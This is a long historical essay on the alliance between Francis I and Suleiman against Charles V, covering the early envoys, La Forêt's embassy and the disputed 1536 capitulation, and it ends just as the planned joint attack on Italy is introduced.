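# The Franco-Ottoman Alliance of Francis I and Suleiman against Charles V

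## France, the Habsburgs and the Ottomans in the 1520s

The Franco-Ottoman alliance was a partnership between Francis I, the Catholic king of France from 1515 to 1547, and Suleiman I, the Muslim sultan of the Ottoman Empire from 1520 to 1566. Both opposed Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and head of the Habsburg dynasty, whom neither could contain alone. The partnership began with secret letters in 1525, became public about ten years later and continued after both men died. Merriman (1944), in *Suleiman the Magnificent*, estimated that it lasted, with interruptions, for nearly three centuries.

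The alliance was a scandal from the start. Christians of the time thought of their states as one community, Christendom, whose princes owed each other help against the infidel, the word both sides used for a person outside their own faith. The king of France bore the title of Most Christian King, and his country had supplied more crusaders than any other. Venice already dealt with the Porte, as Europeans called the Ottoman government in Constantinople, and had kept a resident representative there since 1454, as Veinstein recounts in *Istanbul, carrefour diplomatique*. The representative's position rested on a capitulation, a document in articles by which the sultan swore peace and granted rights to a foreign ruler's subjects. But Venice was a trading republic with colonies near Ottoman territory, and nobody expected France to do the same.

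### The lands around France

Charles owed his power to marriage and inheritance more than to war. Through his father he inherited the Low Countries and the Franche-Comté, which had belonged to the dukes of Burgundy. His mother's parents, Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile, left him Spain, Naples, Sicily and the first Spanish possessions in America. When his other grandfather, the emperor Maximilian, died in January 1519, Charles gained the Austrian lands too, and in June the German electors chose him as emperor. He soon passed Austria, the territory nearest to the Ottomans, to his younger brother Ferdinand.

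Charles's lands nearly encircled France. He held Spain beyond the Pyrenees, the Low Countries to the north and the Franche-Comté to the east, with the German states of the Empire behind it. He also held the southern half of Italy. Charles had reason to worry too, since France lay in the middle of the scattered lands he had inherited and could cut the roads between them.

Francis and Charles quarrelled mainly over Milan, Genoa, Naples and Burgundy. Francis had won the duchy of Milan and the port of Genoa with his victory at Marignano in 1515, but Charles's armies took both from him in 1521 and 1522. Milan was legally a fief of the Empire, and Genoa was the natural landing place for troops coming from Spain. Francis also had an old French claim to the kingdom of Naples, which Charles ruled. Charles, a great-grandson of the last duke to rule Burgundy, wanted to recover that duchy, which the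 French crown had seized in 1477.

Francis had stood for emperor himself in 1519 and campaigned as a crusader, though there is reason to doubt his sincerity. Ursu's *La politique orientale de François Ier* (1908) quotes the secret instructions he gave his envoy to a congress at Cambrai in 1517. The envoy was to propose that France and the Habsburgs divide Italy between them and conquer England together. They would also sign a separate treaty about fighting the Turks, to show to other courts and put them off their guard.

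Meanwhile the Ottomans were advancing. Suleiman's father Selim had conquered Syria and Egypt in 1516 and 1517. Suleiman took Belgrade, the gateway to Hungary, in 1521, and at the end of 1522 he took Rhodes from the Knights of St John, a largely French crusading order under a French grand master. Merriman says that Francis did nothing to save them. In Ursu's more exact and perhaps more damning account, Francis ordered a squadron to the Levant in 1521 but turned it against the Spanish fleet when war with Charles broke out.

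Francis first sought Christian allies against Charles, a case of what historians call balancing, in which weaker powers combine to stop the strongest from dominating them. From 1522 his agents courted the kings of Poland and Hungary and John Zapolya, the governor of Transylvania, but gained little beyond kind words and marriage plans. By early 1525 he was also seeking Muslim help. His enemies caught an envoy on the way to stir up the Moors against Charles, and Ferdinand uncovered a French scheme to bring Turkish raiders from Bosnia into his Austrian provinces. These efforts suggest that Francis was somewhat more willing to work with Muslims than in the common account, in which only his defeat at Pavia in 1525 drove him to it. Charles was also dealing with a Muslim ruler that year, exchanging letters with the Shah of Persia, the sultan's rival.

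### Pavia and the appeals to Suleiman

On 24 February 1525 Charles's army destroyed the French army outside Pavia, in northern Italy, and captured Francis. Francis spent the next year as a prisoner, most of it in Spain, while his mother, Louise of Savoy, governed France as regent.

Someone at the French court, probably Louise, sent an envoy to Constantinople almost at once. The envoy, whose name is lost, travelled with twelve companions, a great jewel for the sultan and some 12,000 ducats. In Bosnia, the Ottoman governor had the whole party killed. Venice's representative in Constantinople reported that the governor excused himself by claiming that the envoy had brought no money. Merriman thinks Habsburg involvement is possible because of Ferdinand's interests in the region, but there is no evidence for it, and the governor could have had the party killed for the treasure alone.

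The second envoy, a Croatian nobleman named John Frangipani, reached Constantinople by early December 1525 with a letter from Louise and another that Francis had written in captivity, hidden in the soles of his boots. Neither letter survives. Historians know about them mainly from Venetian reports and from Ibrahim Pasha, the grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister), who liked to talk about them to Habsburg ambassadors years afterwards. Ibrahim was boastful and had an interest in embarrassing France, but the Venetian reports support his main claim, that Frangipani asked the sultan to attack Charles by land and sea and so force the king's release. Frangipani also threatened that if Suleiman refused, Francis would have to come to terms with Charles, who would then be master of the world.

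Before Suleiman had answered, Francis came to terms anyway. In the Treaty of Madrid, on 14 January 1526, he agreed to:

- hand over Burgundy and its dependencies
- give up his claims to Milan, Genoa, Asti and Naples
- supply troops for a crusade by Charles against the Turks.

Francis had already drawn up a secret protest against these terms and did not intend to keep them. He left Spain in March, giving two of his sons as hostages in his place. In May he joined the pope, Venice and other Italian states in the League of Cognac, an alliance against Charles.

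### What the sultan promised

Frangipani left Constantinople on 8 February 1526 with a letter from Suleiman that has become famous, mostly for its style. The sultan lists his titles and possessions at great length before addressing "Francis, king of the land of France". He acknowledges the request for help, says it is not surprising for emperors to be defeated and taken prisoner, and tells Francis to take courage. He writes that his ancestors never stopped fighting their enemies and that he has followed their example: "Night and day our horse is saddled and our sabre is girt." He tells Francis to ask his ambassador for the rest.

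Suleiman does not commit to a date, an army size or a target, and he never says outright that he will attack Charles. Merriman and Ursu both attribute this to Ottoman habit, since the Porte disliked making written commitments and sent important messages by word of mouth.

There are two versions of the spoken promise. According to Ibrahim, the sultan planned to march through Friuli, at the head of the Adriatic, and surprise the emperor's forces around Milan while an Ottoman and Venetian fleet attacked Spain. According to a Venetian report that goes back indirectly to Frangipani, the fleet was to attack Apulia, in the heel of Italy, and one of two armies was to go by way of "Wallachia", which Ursu takes to mean towards Hungary. Ursu sees no reason to doubt that Suleiman was sincere, and he may have been. But the armies go to different places in the two versions, and such a vague promise left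 the sultan free to go wherever suited him.

Merriman also attributes the caution to the Porte already seeing that Francis would soon be free and would find allies in the West. The timing makes this doubtful. Frangipani left Constantinople twenty-five days after the signing at Madrid, and he needed seven weeks to reach northern Italy. News may have travelled faster than an ambassador, but it had to cover the much longer distance from Madrid to Constantinople.

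In July, Charles's ambassador in Genoa sent him a copy of the letter. Charles could then show Christendom that Francis, the Most Christian King, was writing to the sultan.

### What each ruler wanted

Francis first wanted his own freedom, then the return of his sons, and throughout he wanted Milan and Genoa. An Ottoman attack would help with all of these, because Charles could not use the same money and troops on two fronts.

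Francis is supposed to have told a Venetian ambassador that he could not deny wanting the Turk strong and ready for war. He said he wanted this to weaken the emperor, force him into heavy spending and reassure the other governments that feared the emperor, not for the sake of the Turk, who was an infidel. Popular accounts date the remark to March 1531 and name the ambassador as Giorgio Gritti, which cannot be right as it stands. Gritti was in France that spring and was a son of the doge of Venice, but Ursu shows that he had come as the *sultan's* envoy, officially to collect a debt. Venice had its own men at the French court, and a dispatch of February 1531 in British History Online's *Appendix* of Venetian papers names three of them, none called Gritti.

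The wording and the date are both uncertain, but the sentiment is much less so. Francis told another Venetian ambassador, Marin Giustiniano, that his dealings with the Turks were regrettable but necessary to undermine the emperor and recover Milan. In May 1531, according to a Venetian dispatch that Ursu cites, the king considered where an Ottoman attack would help him most. He preferred Italy to Germany, where even the Lutherans, who opposed Charles, would rally to defend their country.

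Suleiman needed the alliance less than Francis did, and he gained some of its benefits, including prestige, without giving anything in return. The king of an old and respected Christian country had come to him as a suppliant, and Veinstein notes that the sultan treated the friendship from the start as one between protector and protected. Ursu and Merriman add that French recognition gave the Ottomans a kind of legitimacy in Europe, where they had only recently conquered much of their land.

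A rivalry between Suleiman and Charles over who ruled the world lay behind this. Suleiman called himself "the dispenser of crowns to the monarchs on the face of the earth" and regarded the old Roman imperial title of Caesar as his own. Charles claimed it too, and gave greater offence after the pope crowned him in 1530. When a Habsburg envoy brought a letter from Charles to Constantinople in 1533, Ibrahim went through the emperor's titles in a rage. He asked how Charles could call himself king of Jerusalem when the sultan held the city, and why he called himself duke of Athens. The dispute was partly about vanity, but neither ruler could accept the other as an equal without giving up something he claimed in front of his own subjects.

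The most practical Ottoman interest was in keeping Christendom divided. The alternative was the one set out in the Treaty of Madrid, under which a defeated France would send troops to a crusade led by Charles. Hope of Ottoman help gave Francis a reason to go on fighting. Ibrahim also encouraged the quarrel on the Habsburg side by making sure that Habsburg ambassadors heard about every friendly message from France. He followed the religious split in Germany too, and once boasted that he could make Luther and the pope sit down together and hold a council.

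Merriman points out that Suleiman had both religious and political reasons to fight the Habsburgs, whereas Francis had an interest in allying with the sultan but was discouraged by his title and his faith. This difference mattered later, as Francis spent years trying to benefit from the alliance without admitting to it.

### Did France cause the invasion of Hungary?

On 29 August 1526, six months after Frangipani left Constantinople, Suleiman destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohács. King Louis II of Hungary, brother-in-law to both Charles and Ferdinand, died in the rout. Charles wrote to the German princes that the sultan had gone to war on Francis's advice, and Francis answered that the emperor was more to blame.

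The Ottoman historian Kemal Pasha Zadeh supports the charge. In his account of the campaign, he counted the French king's plea among its principal causes and even wrote that Francis had incited the sultan against Louis in particular. Ursu dismisses this as embellishment meant to hide a desire for conquest, and an admirer of Suleiman would understandably prefer to describe the war as the rescue of an unhappy king.

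Ursu instead accepts the account that the grand vizier Ibrahim gave Ferdinand's ambassadors in 1530. In that account, the army had been meant for Italy, but Louis insulted the sultan by detaining his envoy and giving him no proper answer, and Francis wrote to say that he was free and to thank Suleiman for his offer. With no captive left to rescue, the sultan turned on Hungary. But Francis sent that letter in July 1526, when, as Ursu himself notes, Suleiman was already in the field against Louis, so it cannot have redirected the army. Word of Francis's release may have reached the Porte earlier by another route. Ibrahim also had an obvious motive for telling Habsburg ambassadors that Hungary had brought the war on itself.

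Merriman takes a middle view, that Suleiman's own ambitions were driving him towards Hungary and the French appeal let him present the campaign as help for a friend. This fits the facts best, since Suleiman had taken Belgrade in 1521, years before any French envoy arrived, and the road into Hungary had been open since. *The Franco-Ottoman Alliance of the 16th Century* (Witzel, 1986) goes further and calls Francis's role as instigator a misconception that historians reached by moralising about him. That may understate Francis's responsibility, because he did ask for a war on the Habsburgs, and his request certainly supplied a justification and may have affected the timing. But the evidence does not support the claim that Mohács would not have happened without him.

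Francis gained little from the Ottoman victory at Mohács. Ursu calls the battle an indirect blow to the Habsburgs that benefited France. Merriman calls it a grievous disappointment, because Louis's death brought Ferdinand the crown of Bohemia and a claim to that of Hungary. Merriman seems right about the immediate result, but Ferdinand then had to spend years fighting for Hungary against Zapolya, whom the sultan supported. In October 1526 Francis, anxious about his reputation, proposed that the German princes join him in an alliance against the Turks.

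### Barbarossa and the galley fleets

Francis badly needed a fleet after 1528, when Andrea Doria, the Genoese admiral who had served him, defected to Charles and gave him control of the western Mediterranean. An Ottoman fleet could reach Genoa, while an Ottoman army on the Danube was far from Milan and went where Suleiman wanted it.

Hayreddin Barbarossa was the man who could challenge Doria. He and his brother Oruç were corsairs, raiders who lived by capturing ships and coastal villagers. They seized Algiers in 1516, and Oruç died fighting the Spanish two years later. Hayreddin then offered his allegiance to the sultan in return for troops and protection, and made Algiers the main base for raids on Spain and Italy. In 1533 Suleiman took him into his service as admiral. Merriman dates the formal appointment to the spring of 1534, when Barbarossa was in his late sixties, and puts his force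 at more than a hundred ships and 10,000 soldiers. Francis had already received Barbarossa's representatives in France in July 1533.

His warships were galleys, and their limits shaped the allies' later operations at sea. A galley was a long, narrow, low vessel that used sails when the wind served and oars when it did not. It could move in a calm, manoeuvre close to shore and land soldiers on a beach, which made it well suited to raiding and supporting sieges. A typical galley carried around 150 rowers, plus sailors and soldiers, and had hardly any room for stores. The rowers drank so much in the summer heat that the water ran out after about two weeks at most, so a fleet had to keep putting in to shore for water and food. Low sides also made galleys dangerous in heavy seas, and commanders mostly used them from spring to autumn. A fleet from Constantinople spent weeks of that season just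 reaching French waters. Its admiral then had to start for home before the weather broke, or find a friendly harbour that would feed thousands of men through the winter.

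## The envoys and the unratified treaty of 1536

An Ottoman fleet and a French army could work together only if the two courts agreed on a plan months in advance, but for ten years they had no regular way to do so. Letters took weeks to arrive, and Charles's agents hunted the men who carried them. Francis relied on a handful of foreign agents until 1535, when he sent Jean de La Forêt to live in Constantinople as his ambassador. A text exists of the treaty of February 1536 that many books credit to La Forêt. It is about trade, and the sultan probably never ratified it, though these books often call it the treaty of alliance.

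### Agents whom the king could disown

Veinstein points out that the early agents were all foreigners, some of high birth, who knew eastern or southern Europe and had broken with Charles for good. Frangipani's successors were the Castilian Antonio Rincón, the Italians Cesare Cantelmo of Naples and Camillo Orsini, and Serafin Gučetić, a merchant from Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a small Adriatic republic that paid tribute to the sultan. Some carried credentials addressed to the king of Hungary instead of the sultan, so that Francis could deny having an ambassador at the Porte. He also tried to keep the agents secret from the part of his court that disapproved of the policy.

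The Ottomans did not help the French disguise these missions. European courts distinguished carefully between grades of envoy, but Suleiman and his ministers called all these men ambassadors of the king of France and advertised an envoy's presence whenever it suited them.

In 1532 Francis sent Rincón to talk Suleiman out of another campaign in Hungary, because he wanted the Ottomans to attack Italy rather than Germany. Rincón fell ill on the way and did not reach the sultan until July, when the army was already at Belgrade. Suleiman welcomed him with cannon fire and illuminated tents. Veinstein thinks the display was meant for two envoys from Ferdinand, who were in the same camp and impatient to negotiate.

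Suleiman turned him down. Testa's *Recueil des traités de la Porte ottomane* (1864), a collection of Ottoman treaties, gives the sultan's answer. He said he would gladly have turned back for the sake of his old friendship with France, but he had come too far, and people would say he was afraid of Charles. He was also surprised that Francis should plead for a man who had treated him so badly. He added that Charles was no Christian, since he had imprisoned the pope and held him to ransom.

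The visit gave Suleiman a public show of French friendship but gained Francis nothing. In June, before he knew how Rincón had fared, Francis had hedged by making an alliance with Henry VIII of England to resist the Ottoman advance. The alliance had no practical result, but he could hardly have signed it with an official ambassador in the sultan's camp.

### The Alexandria privileges and the merchants' truce

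French merchants were trading in Egypt before the alliance began. In 1507 Egypt's Mamluk sultan granted privileges to the French and the Catalans, who shared a consul at Alexandria. Selim renewed them in 1517 after he conquered Egypt, as did Suleiman on 20 September 1528. The 1528 text let the merchants come and go safely and buy any goods that were not prohibited. Their consul judged disputes among them, except where there had been bloodshed. No merchant was liable for another's debts unless he had guaranteed them. If a ship was wrecked and everyone drowned, the consul recovered the cargo. The merchants could also repair their churches in Alexandria. The customs house paid the consul's salary every month.

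Bourrilly (1901), in *L'ambassade de La Forest et de Marillac à Constantinople*, connects this confirmation with a visit Rincón made to the sultan that year. But according to the document, the consul, Jean Benoist, appeared before the sultan and asked for it. The Catalans were Charles's subjects, so Suleiman was granting Charles's merchants the same terms as Francis's. The confirmation looks like a routine renewal that owed little to the alliance. In the same month Suleiman refused, in very friendly terms, Francis's own request for the return of a church in Jerusalem that had become a mosque.

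The next agreement did come out of the alliance. Gučetić negotiated it secretly with the grand vizier Ibrahim at Aleppo in the spring of 1534, and Veinstein calls it the first Franco-Ottoman treaty. It was a "merchants' truce", which was odd for two countries that were not at war with each other. Veinstein takes this as a sign of how hard it was to find a respectable name for the relationship. The embarrassment was mostly French, since Islamic law, as Veinstein explains elsewhere, allowed diplomatic relations with infidel states within strict limits.

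Francis kept the truce quiet for months, but he stopped hiding it after an embassy from Barbarossa arrived at Châtellerault in November 1534 and travelled with him to Paris, attracting general curiosity. Veinstein says that Francis published the truce in January 1535. La Forêt's instructions, written that February, still include a promise to Barbarossa that the king will publish the truces protecting trade and navigation, so there may have been more than one agreement, or publication may have been delayed. Charles's ambassador assumed that the talk of trade was cover for a military understanding, and Bourrilly thinks the ambassador was right.

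Gučetić was back in France early in 1535 with horses and a present from Ibrahim. On 24 February the treasury granted him 500 écus for his trouble and another 500 for a return journey. He was to warn the sultan that Charles was arming, and he may also have carried an offer of French ports for Barbarossa's fleet. The sultan's campaign diary records a French ambassador on 26 May, on the border of Syria and Iraq. Veinstein accepts that this was probably Gučetić. Testa believed that La Forêt had gone to the sultan's camp, but La Forêt did not land at Constantinople until 8 June. In August Charles's men seized Gučetić as he crossed the Adriatic on his way home. They took his letters and his presents for Francis, which supposedly included an extraordinarily large turquoise. The French ambassador at Charles's court eventually got him out of prison in Naples.

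### The first resident ambassador

La Forêt was a very different sort of envoy, a Frenchman from Auvergne who had made his career as a secretary. As a young man he had lived in Italy and studied under Janus Lascaris, a Greek scholar originally from Constantinople. Lascaris sent him home in 1524 with a recommendation as Greek tutor to the royal children, but the post was already filled. La Forêt instead went to work for the chancellor, Antoine Duprat, a fellow Auvergnat and one of the makers of the Ottoman policy. Duprat wanted to become a cardinal, and in 1526 he sent La Forêt to Rome to arrange it. La Forêt returned with promises, which the pope kept the following year. This mission was useful preparation for Constantinople, as was his knowledge of Italian and modern Greek.

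He took his cousin Charles de Marillac as secretary. Marillac had come under suspicion in France because of his friendships with religious reformers. Guillaume Postel, a remarkable linguist, also went along to look for Greek manuscripts. Veinstein suspects that this search may have helped disguise the embassy's real purpose.

The treasury paid La Forêt 11,260 livres for 563 days, or twenty livres a day. Its register gives his destination as "certain princes and lords" of the lands overseas, although he was preparing quite openly and Charles's ambassador had reported the mission by the end of January. Nobody knows whether 563 days was the intended length of the embassy or the period covered by the first payment. Francis liked permanent embassies and increased their number from one to ten during his reign, but no document records his plans for this one. He does not seem to have told the sultan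 about the embassy in advance.

Duprat's instructions to La Forêt, dated 11 February 1535, deal mainly with joint military action against Charles and a request for a million in gold. Testa says that La Forêt was also supposed to seek confirmation of the old trading privileges. But Bourrilly found only a few lines about commerce in the instructions for dealing with Barbarossa, and none in those for dealing with Suleiman. Veinstein agrees that the instructions do not mention a capitulation. La Forêt may therefore have begun the commercial negotiation on his own initiative, or on orders that have not survived.

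When La Forêt arrived in the capital, Suleiman and Ibrahim were away fighting Persia, and the governor apparently did not know who he was. According to Postel, the governor accused him of being a spy. La Forêt persuaded him otherwise, then waited about six months for the sultan, who returned at the end of 1535. The text of the treaty dates from February 1536.

### The articles of February 1536

The document is dated February 1535. The French still began the year at Easter, so this is February 1536 by modern reckoning, which is why older books disagree about the year. In the preamble, La Forêt and Ibrahim discuss the miseries of war and the benefits of peace, then agree on the terms that follow. The French text that Testa prints has seventeen unnumbered articles.

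The first article establishes peace between the two rulers while both live. Their subjects may travel and trade freely in each other's lands. The second lets them deal in any goods that are not prohibited, paying only the customary duties. Ottoman subjects in France pay what the French pay, and the French in the Ottoman Empire pay what the Turks pay. A later article exempts French residents who have lived in the empire for less than ten continuous years from the taxes and labour that the sultan requires of his own subjects. Ottoman subjects in France get the same exemption.

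Several articles concern the courts. The king may send a representative, whom the text calls a *baile*, to Constantinople or elsewhere in the empire, and keep a consul at Alexandria. These officials judge all civil and criminal cases between French subjects, and the sultan's officers must help enforce their decisions. If a *cadi*, an Ottoman judge, rules in such a case, his judgment is void, even if the merchants asked him to hear it.

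Different rules apply to disputes with the sultan's subjects. Anyone who brings a civil claim against a Frenchman must produce a document in the Frenchman's own hand, or one from a *cadi*, *baile* or consul. Witnesses cannot override it, and the court cannot hear the case unless the Frenchman's interpreter is present. These rules were valuable to foreigners who did not know the language and had few local witnesses. Criminal charges bypass the local judge and go to the Porte or, in its absence, to the sultan's chief lieutenant in the area.

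The short article on religion allows French merchants and their servants to practise their faith, and forbids anyone to treat them as Muslims unless they declare of their own free will that they have converted. It applies only to the king's subjects, so it does not protect the sultan's own Christian subjects.

Under the most ambitious article, each ruler and his subjects would free every slave and prisoner they held from the other side, including those who had changed religion. Neither side would be allowed to enslave the other's people from then on. If a corsair broke the rule, the ruler in whose territory he turned up would have to punish him and return what he had stolen. This would have been hard to enforce, since Barbarossa and many of his captains lived by raiding.

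Merchant ships that meet the other ruler's war fleet must lower their sails and raise their flag, and the fleet must then let them go. When two private ships meet, each shows its flag and fires one gun in salute, and neither may board or search the other. French ships can buy supplies in Ottoman ports. The articles also cover shipwrecks, wills, debtors who flee and runaway slaves, and forbid Ottoman officials from forcing French merchants, sailors or ships into the sultan's service.

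The last two articles matter most for the treaty's legal status. The pope and the kings of England and Scotland may join the peace if they ratify it within eight months. Suleiman and Francis must each confirm the treaty within six months and then publish it in Constantinople, Alexandria, Marseille, Narbonne and other major towns.

### What La Forêt borrowed and what he left out

Most of this was not new. Veinstein traces the articles directly to the capitulations that Venice had obtained from earlier sultans. The word *baile* is the French form of *bailo*, the title of Venice's representative in Constantinople. The Venetian capitulation of 1482 already let the *bailo* settle his countrymen's disputes according to their own customs, with help from the local police. The 1513 capitulation protected him from liability for his countrymen's debts and sent any lawsuit against him to the sultan's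 council.

La Forêt gave his French *baile* a more modest role than the Venetian *bailo*'s. The Venetian texts set the *bailo*'s stay at three years and provided for a successor, but La Forêt left this out. He was vague about where the *baile* would live and gave him hardly any powers beyond a consul's. Veinstein suggests that he was trying not to commit Francis too far or alarm the sultan with an ambitious novelty. La Forêt did not apply the title to himself and appears in the preamble as the king's ambassador.

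Bourrilly finds that the text repeats many of the concessions in the Alexandria privileges of 1528 in clearer and broader language, and extends them from Egypt to the whole empire. He regards the release of prisoners and the rules for ships at sea as new, and as evidence that the two countries had become closer.

The articles never mention Charles. They promise no troops, ships or money, set out no plan of attack, and do not commit either ruler to defend the other. The clause about the pope would make little sense in a military pact, since Francis could hardly invite the head of the Church to join an alliance with the infidel against the emperor.

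Testa believes that La Forêt also concluded a separate treaty of alliance. According to him, a treaty of 1553, made under Francis's son Henry II, repeated the earlier treaty's clause about who would keep the towns that an Ottoman fleet captured in Italy. But he admits that no surviving document sets out the terms on which the French kings and the sultans were allied. Bourrilly thinks a second treaty unlikely, arguing that the two sides could make plans without one because La Forêt was on hand to talk to the sultan's ministers. The 1553 clause does suggest some earlier understanding about conquests, but that could have been an oral agreement of the kind the Porte preferred.

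France and the Ottoman Empire therefore did not sign a formal alliance treaty in 1536. Ursu's claim that their relations led to a political and military alliance reasonably describes what they tried to do together, but the alliance rested on letters, conversations and the ambassador's presence.

Later writers altered the text in other ways too. Testa quotes a summary that Mouradgea d'Ohsson, a historian of the Ottoman Empire, published in 1791. It includes two provisions that are not in the French text: merchants from other European nations may sail under the French flag, and Catholic clergy, under French protection, are put in charge of the holy places in Palestine.

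### Messenger and hostage

In March 1536, shortly after La Forêt drew up his articles, Suleiman had Ibrahim executed. La Forêt lost the man he had been instructed to approach first. On 5 April, ten months after the ambassador arrived, the sultan wrote to Francis to acknowledge La Forêt's credentials.

Suleiman's letter assured Francis that their friendship continued, which he needed to hear after the fall of the minister who had handled it. It also described La Forêt's reception. He had spoken to the sultan's council, which passed on what he said, but unlike Rincón at Belgrade, he had not been admitted to kiss the sultan's hand. To the king's wish that his ambassador should live in Constantinople, Suleiman answered "qu'il demeure!" ("let him stay!"). He attached no conditions but also gave no guarantees, so France held only at the sultan's pleasure a right that the Venetians had written into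 their treaties over decades.

The Ottomans kept no permanent ambassadors in Europe until the end of the eighteenth century, and they relied heavily on foreign resident ambassadors for information. Veinstein adds that Suleiman regarded the French ambassador as under his own orders as much as the king's. Suleiman took La Forêt with him on campaign to Albania in 1537.

A letter that La Forêt wrote from there in July 1537, which Bourrilly prints, shows that Suleiman could get answers from France quickly through him, though they were not always true. Couriers from France went first to Ayas Pasha, Ibrahim's successor as grand vizier, who sent them on to La Forêt and asked him for a written summary of the news. When letters arrived from the king, La Forêt rode a full day to the sultan's camp, where the ministers questioned him at length, especially about whether the pope was helping Charles. To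 protect the pope from an Ottoman attack, he told them that the pope was neutral and had given Charles only a few galleys and a small sum of money. He admitted in the letter that he had understated the sum. Somebody had also sent him letters stolen from a Venetian courier. He disapproved of the theft, but he read what he could and told the ministers what he had learned.

The Ottomans also used resident ambassadors as hostages. When they went to war with a state, they imprisoned or confined its ambassador, which kept him from spying and put pressure on his government. When Ferdinand wanted his own envoy released, Suleiman told him that ambassadors answered for their masters' promises and had to suffer as hostages if their masters broke them. A special envoy might already have gone home when trouble came, but a resident was always within reach. The treatment was often mild. Suleiman imprisoned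 the Venetian *bailo* during the war of 1537 to 1540, but let him out in November 1539, after peace talks had started, to attend the circumcision festivities of two of the sultan's sons. Veinstein finds no case of the Ottomans executing a Christian ambassador accredited to them in Istanbul.

La Forêt died of plague at Vlorë in September 1537, and Marillac, who took over, badly wanted to go home. Suleiman refused, on the grounds that he would have nobody to deal with. Marillac took this for an excuse and believed that the sultan was keeping him as security for the king's behaviour. He may have been right, since Francis changed course often enough to give Suleiman a reason to want a hostage. But Suleiman was also in the middle of a war and had good reason to want an envoy at hand, so he could easily have had both motives. Francis could not hold an Ottoman envoy in return, because Suleiman had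 no resident in France.

Marillac sent home the other members of La Forêt's party, who were worn out by what he called three years of toil and sickness among "this barbarous nation". Francis went back to men of action for his next two ambassadors. Rincón served until Charles's men murdered him in 1541, and Polin, a soldier, succeeded him. Both travelled so much that they were hardly residents, and deputies filled in for them. France had a grand and settled embassy only from 1547, under Gabriel d'Aramon, who stayed for six years. By the 1560s Suleiman himself described having a French ambassador at the Porte as customary.

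### Was the draft ever in force?

Historians have argued about the articles of 1536 for about a century. Bourrilly treated them as a treaty that La Forêt and the sultan had signed. Gaston Zeller later called them a legend, while Joseph Billioud defended them. The French national library's online guide, *Capitulations*, still presents the question as a disagreement between Zeller and Billioud. Veinstein thinks the text is genuine, but that it is a proposal La Forêt wrote, perhaps after talking to Ibrahim, and that the sultan never ratified it.

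The best evidence for this comes from Rincón. In September 1539, as ambassador, he told the constable of France, Anne de Montmorency, that he had a copy of the articles the late La Forêt had "made and proposed" while Ibrahim was alive. He thought he had sent the king a copy the previous December. Rincón knew the Porte well and had no obvious reason to play down a French success. His words show that the articles are not a later forgery, which counts against Zeller if "legend" means an invention. They also suggest that the articles never got beyond a proposal. It would also be odd for the king to need a copy from Constantinople if he already had a ratified treaty.

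The draft supports the same conclusion. Under its terms, prisoners go free once both rulers have confirmed it, which they have six months to do. Bourrilly assumed that this had still to happen. He knew that Marillac visited France in 1536 and guessed that he had come for the king's ratification. But Marillac did not start back from Lyon until September, when the six months had run out. The draft also names two protectors of the peace, the grand master of France and the sultan's commander-in-chief. The commander-in-chief was Ibrahim, whom Suleiman put to death in March. After that, Suleiman would have been ratifying a document that gave the executed man an important role. Veinstein mentions the execution only as a possible reason for the failure, which is fair, since a new grand vizier could have revived the negotiation with a different name in the text.

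Bourrilly's article contains further evidence, although he does not use it this way. In February 1537 the French ambassador in Rome, defending Francis to an angry pope, said the king had merely extended for three years a truce with the Turks that was about to expire. He said that truce dated from the time of the previous pope, who died in September 1534. This sounds like the merchants' truce of Aleppo, though Bourrilly thinks an early truce may have been with Barbarossa. The ambassador was obviously trying to make the truce sound old and unimportant, but Charles's ambassador in Rome also reported the renewal. Renewing a three-year truce would have had little point if the two rulers had already sworn peace for life.

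Later French diplomats looked for the treaty and could not find it. In 1580 Jacques de Germigny, the French ambassador, asked the Porte to search its registers for the "very advantageous" capitulation of La Forêt's time. Ottoman officials said they had no such document. Germigny had no Turkish original among the embassy's papers either, and he asked the king to have the files of former ministers searched in France. His account implies that the Ottomans knew what the articles contained and were in no hurry to find them. In 1596 Henry IV had his own archives searched and found a copy of the articles, which he described as concluded between Francis and Suleiman, but a French copy does not establish whether the sultan had agreed to them.

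A missing original is weak evidence by itself. The originals of the later French capitulations are lost too, and nobody doubts that they existed. Missing documents are also sometimes found. Dipratu (2024), in *The French Capitulation (‘ahdname) of 1604*, notes that the original of Suleiman's first letter to Francis was found only in 1994. He himself found a certified copy of the 1604 capitulation, miscatalogued, in the French national archives. But the later capitulations, from 1569 onward, at least survive in Ottoman Turkish copies.

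François Savary de Brèves, French ambassador from 1593 to 1604, assembled a large manuscript of Ottoman documents to defend French merchants' rights (Panaite 2019, in *East Encounters West*). It opens with the capitulations of 1569, 1581 and 1597 but omits the 1536 text, which he could have known because French-language collections from the period often include it. Panaite concludes that the 1536 text never had legal force.

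The main counterargument comes from the historian Joseph Matuz, who drew attention to two little-known orders of Suleiman. Arıkan, in *1536 Kapitülasyonları ve Cumhuriyet İdeolojisi*, quotes and agrees with his conclusion that they prove the capitulations were real and valid. Orders from the sultan's government deserve more weight than anything the French wrote for themselves. But these would settle the matter only if they referred specifically to La Forêt's articles, because Suleiman had given the French other undertakings, including the Alexandria privileges. They would also have to be reconciled with Rincón's letter. On balance, Veinstein is probably right.

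### French trade before 1569

French merchants had some protection even without the draft treaty of 1536. Their privileges in Egypt were secure on paper from 1528. From 1534 or 1535, the merchants' truce protected trade and shipping more widely, for three years at a time, and after 1535 the merchants could usually complain to an ambassador or his deputy in Constantinople. They lacked a sworn grant from the sultan that covered the whole empire, fixed the duties and defined the powers of every local judge. Even a ratified treaty would have given them this for only eleven years, because the peace of 1536 was to last only while both rulers lived, and Francis died in 1547.

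The weakness of the French position became clear in the 1560s. Between 1565 and 1569 the Ottoman government held up French cargoes at Alexandria at the request of Joseph Nasi, a Jewish favourite of the court. It did so even though the sultans called the French king a friend and Alexandria was the one port where the French had confirmed privileges, dating from 1528. Veinstein (2010), in *Histoire turque et ottomane*, compared what the sultans told the king about the embargo with their orders to their own officials and found that the two agreed, so the embargo was official policy.

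In October 1569 Suleiman's son, Selim II, granted Charles IX of France a capitulation, the first for which an Ottoman text survives. Selim's successors granted new ones in 1581, 1597 and 1604. In 1581 Germigny, who had searched in vain for the treaty of 1536, asked for two originals, one for the embassy and one to send to France, in case either went missing.

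## The joint attack on Italy planned for 1535 to 1537

When La Forêt left for the Ottoman Empire in February 1535, he carried a plan of campaign. Duprat had written it into two sets of instructions, dated 11 February, one for dealing with Barbarossa and the other with Suleiman. These instructions are the clearest surviving account of what Francis wanted from the alliance. Until then he had mostly hoped for an Ottoman attack that would tie down Charles's money and troops somewhere else. Now he wanted French and Ottoman forces to attack Italy in the same summer, each with its own targets. They never managed it in the next three years, though an Ottoman army landed in the heel of Italy in 1537.

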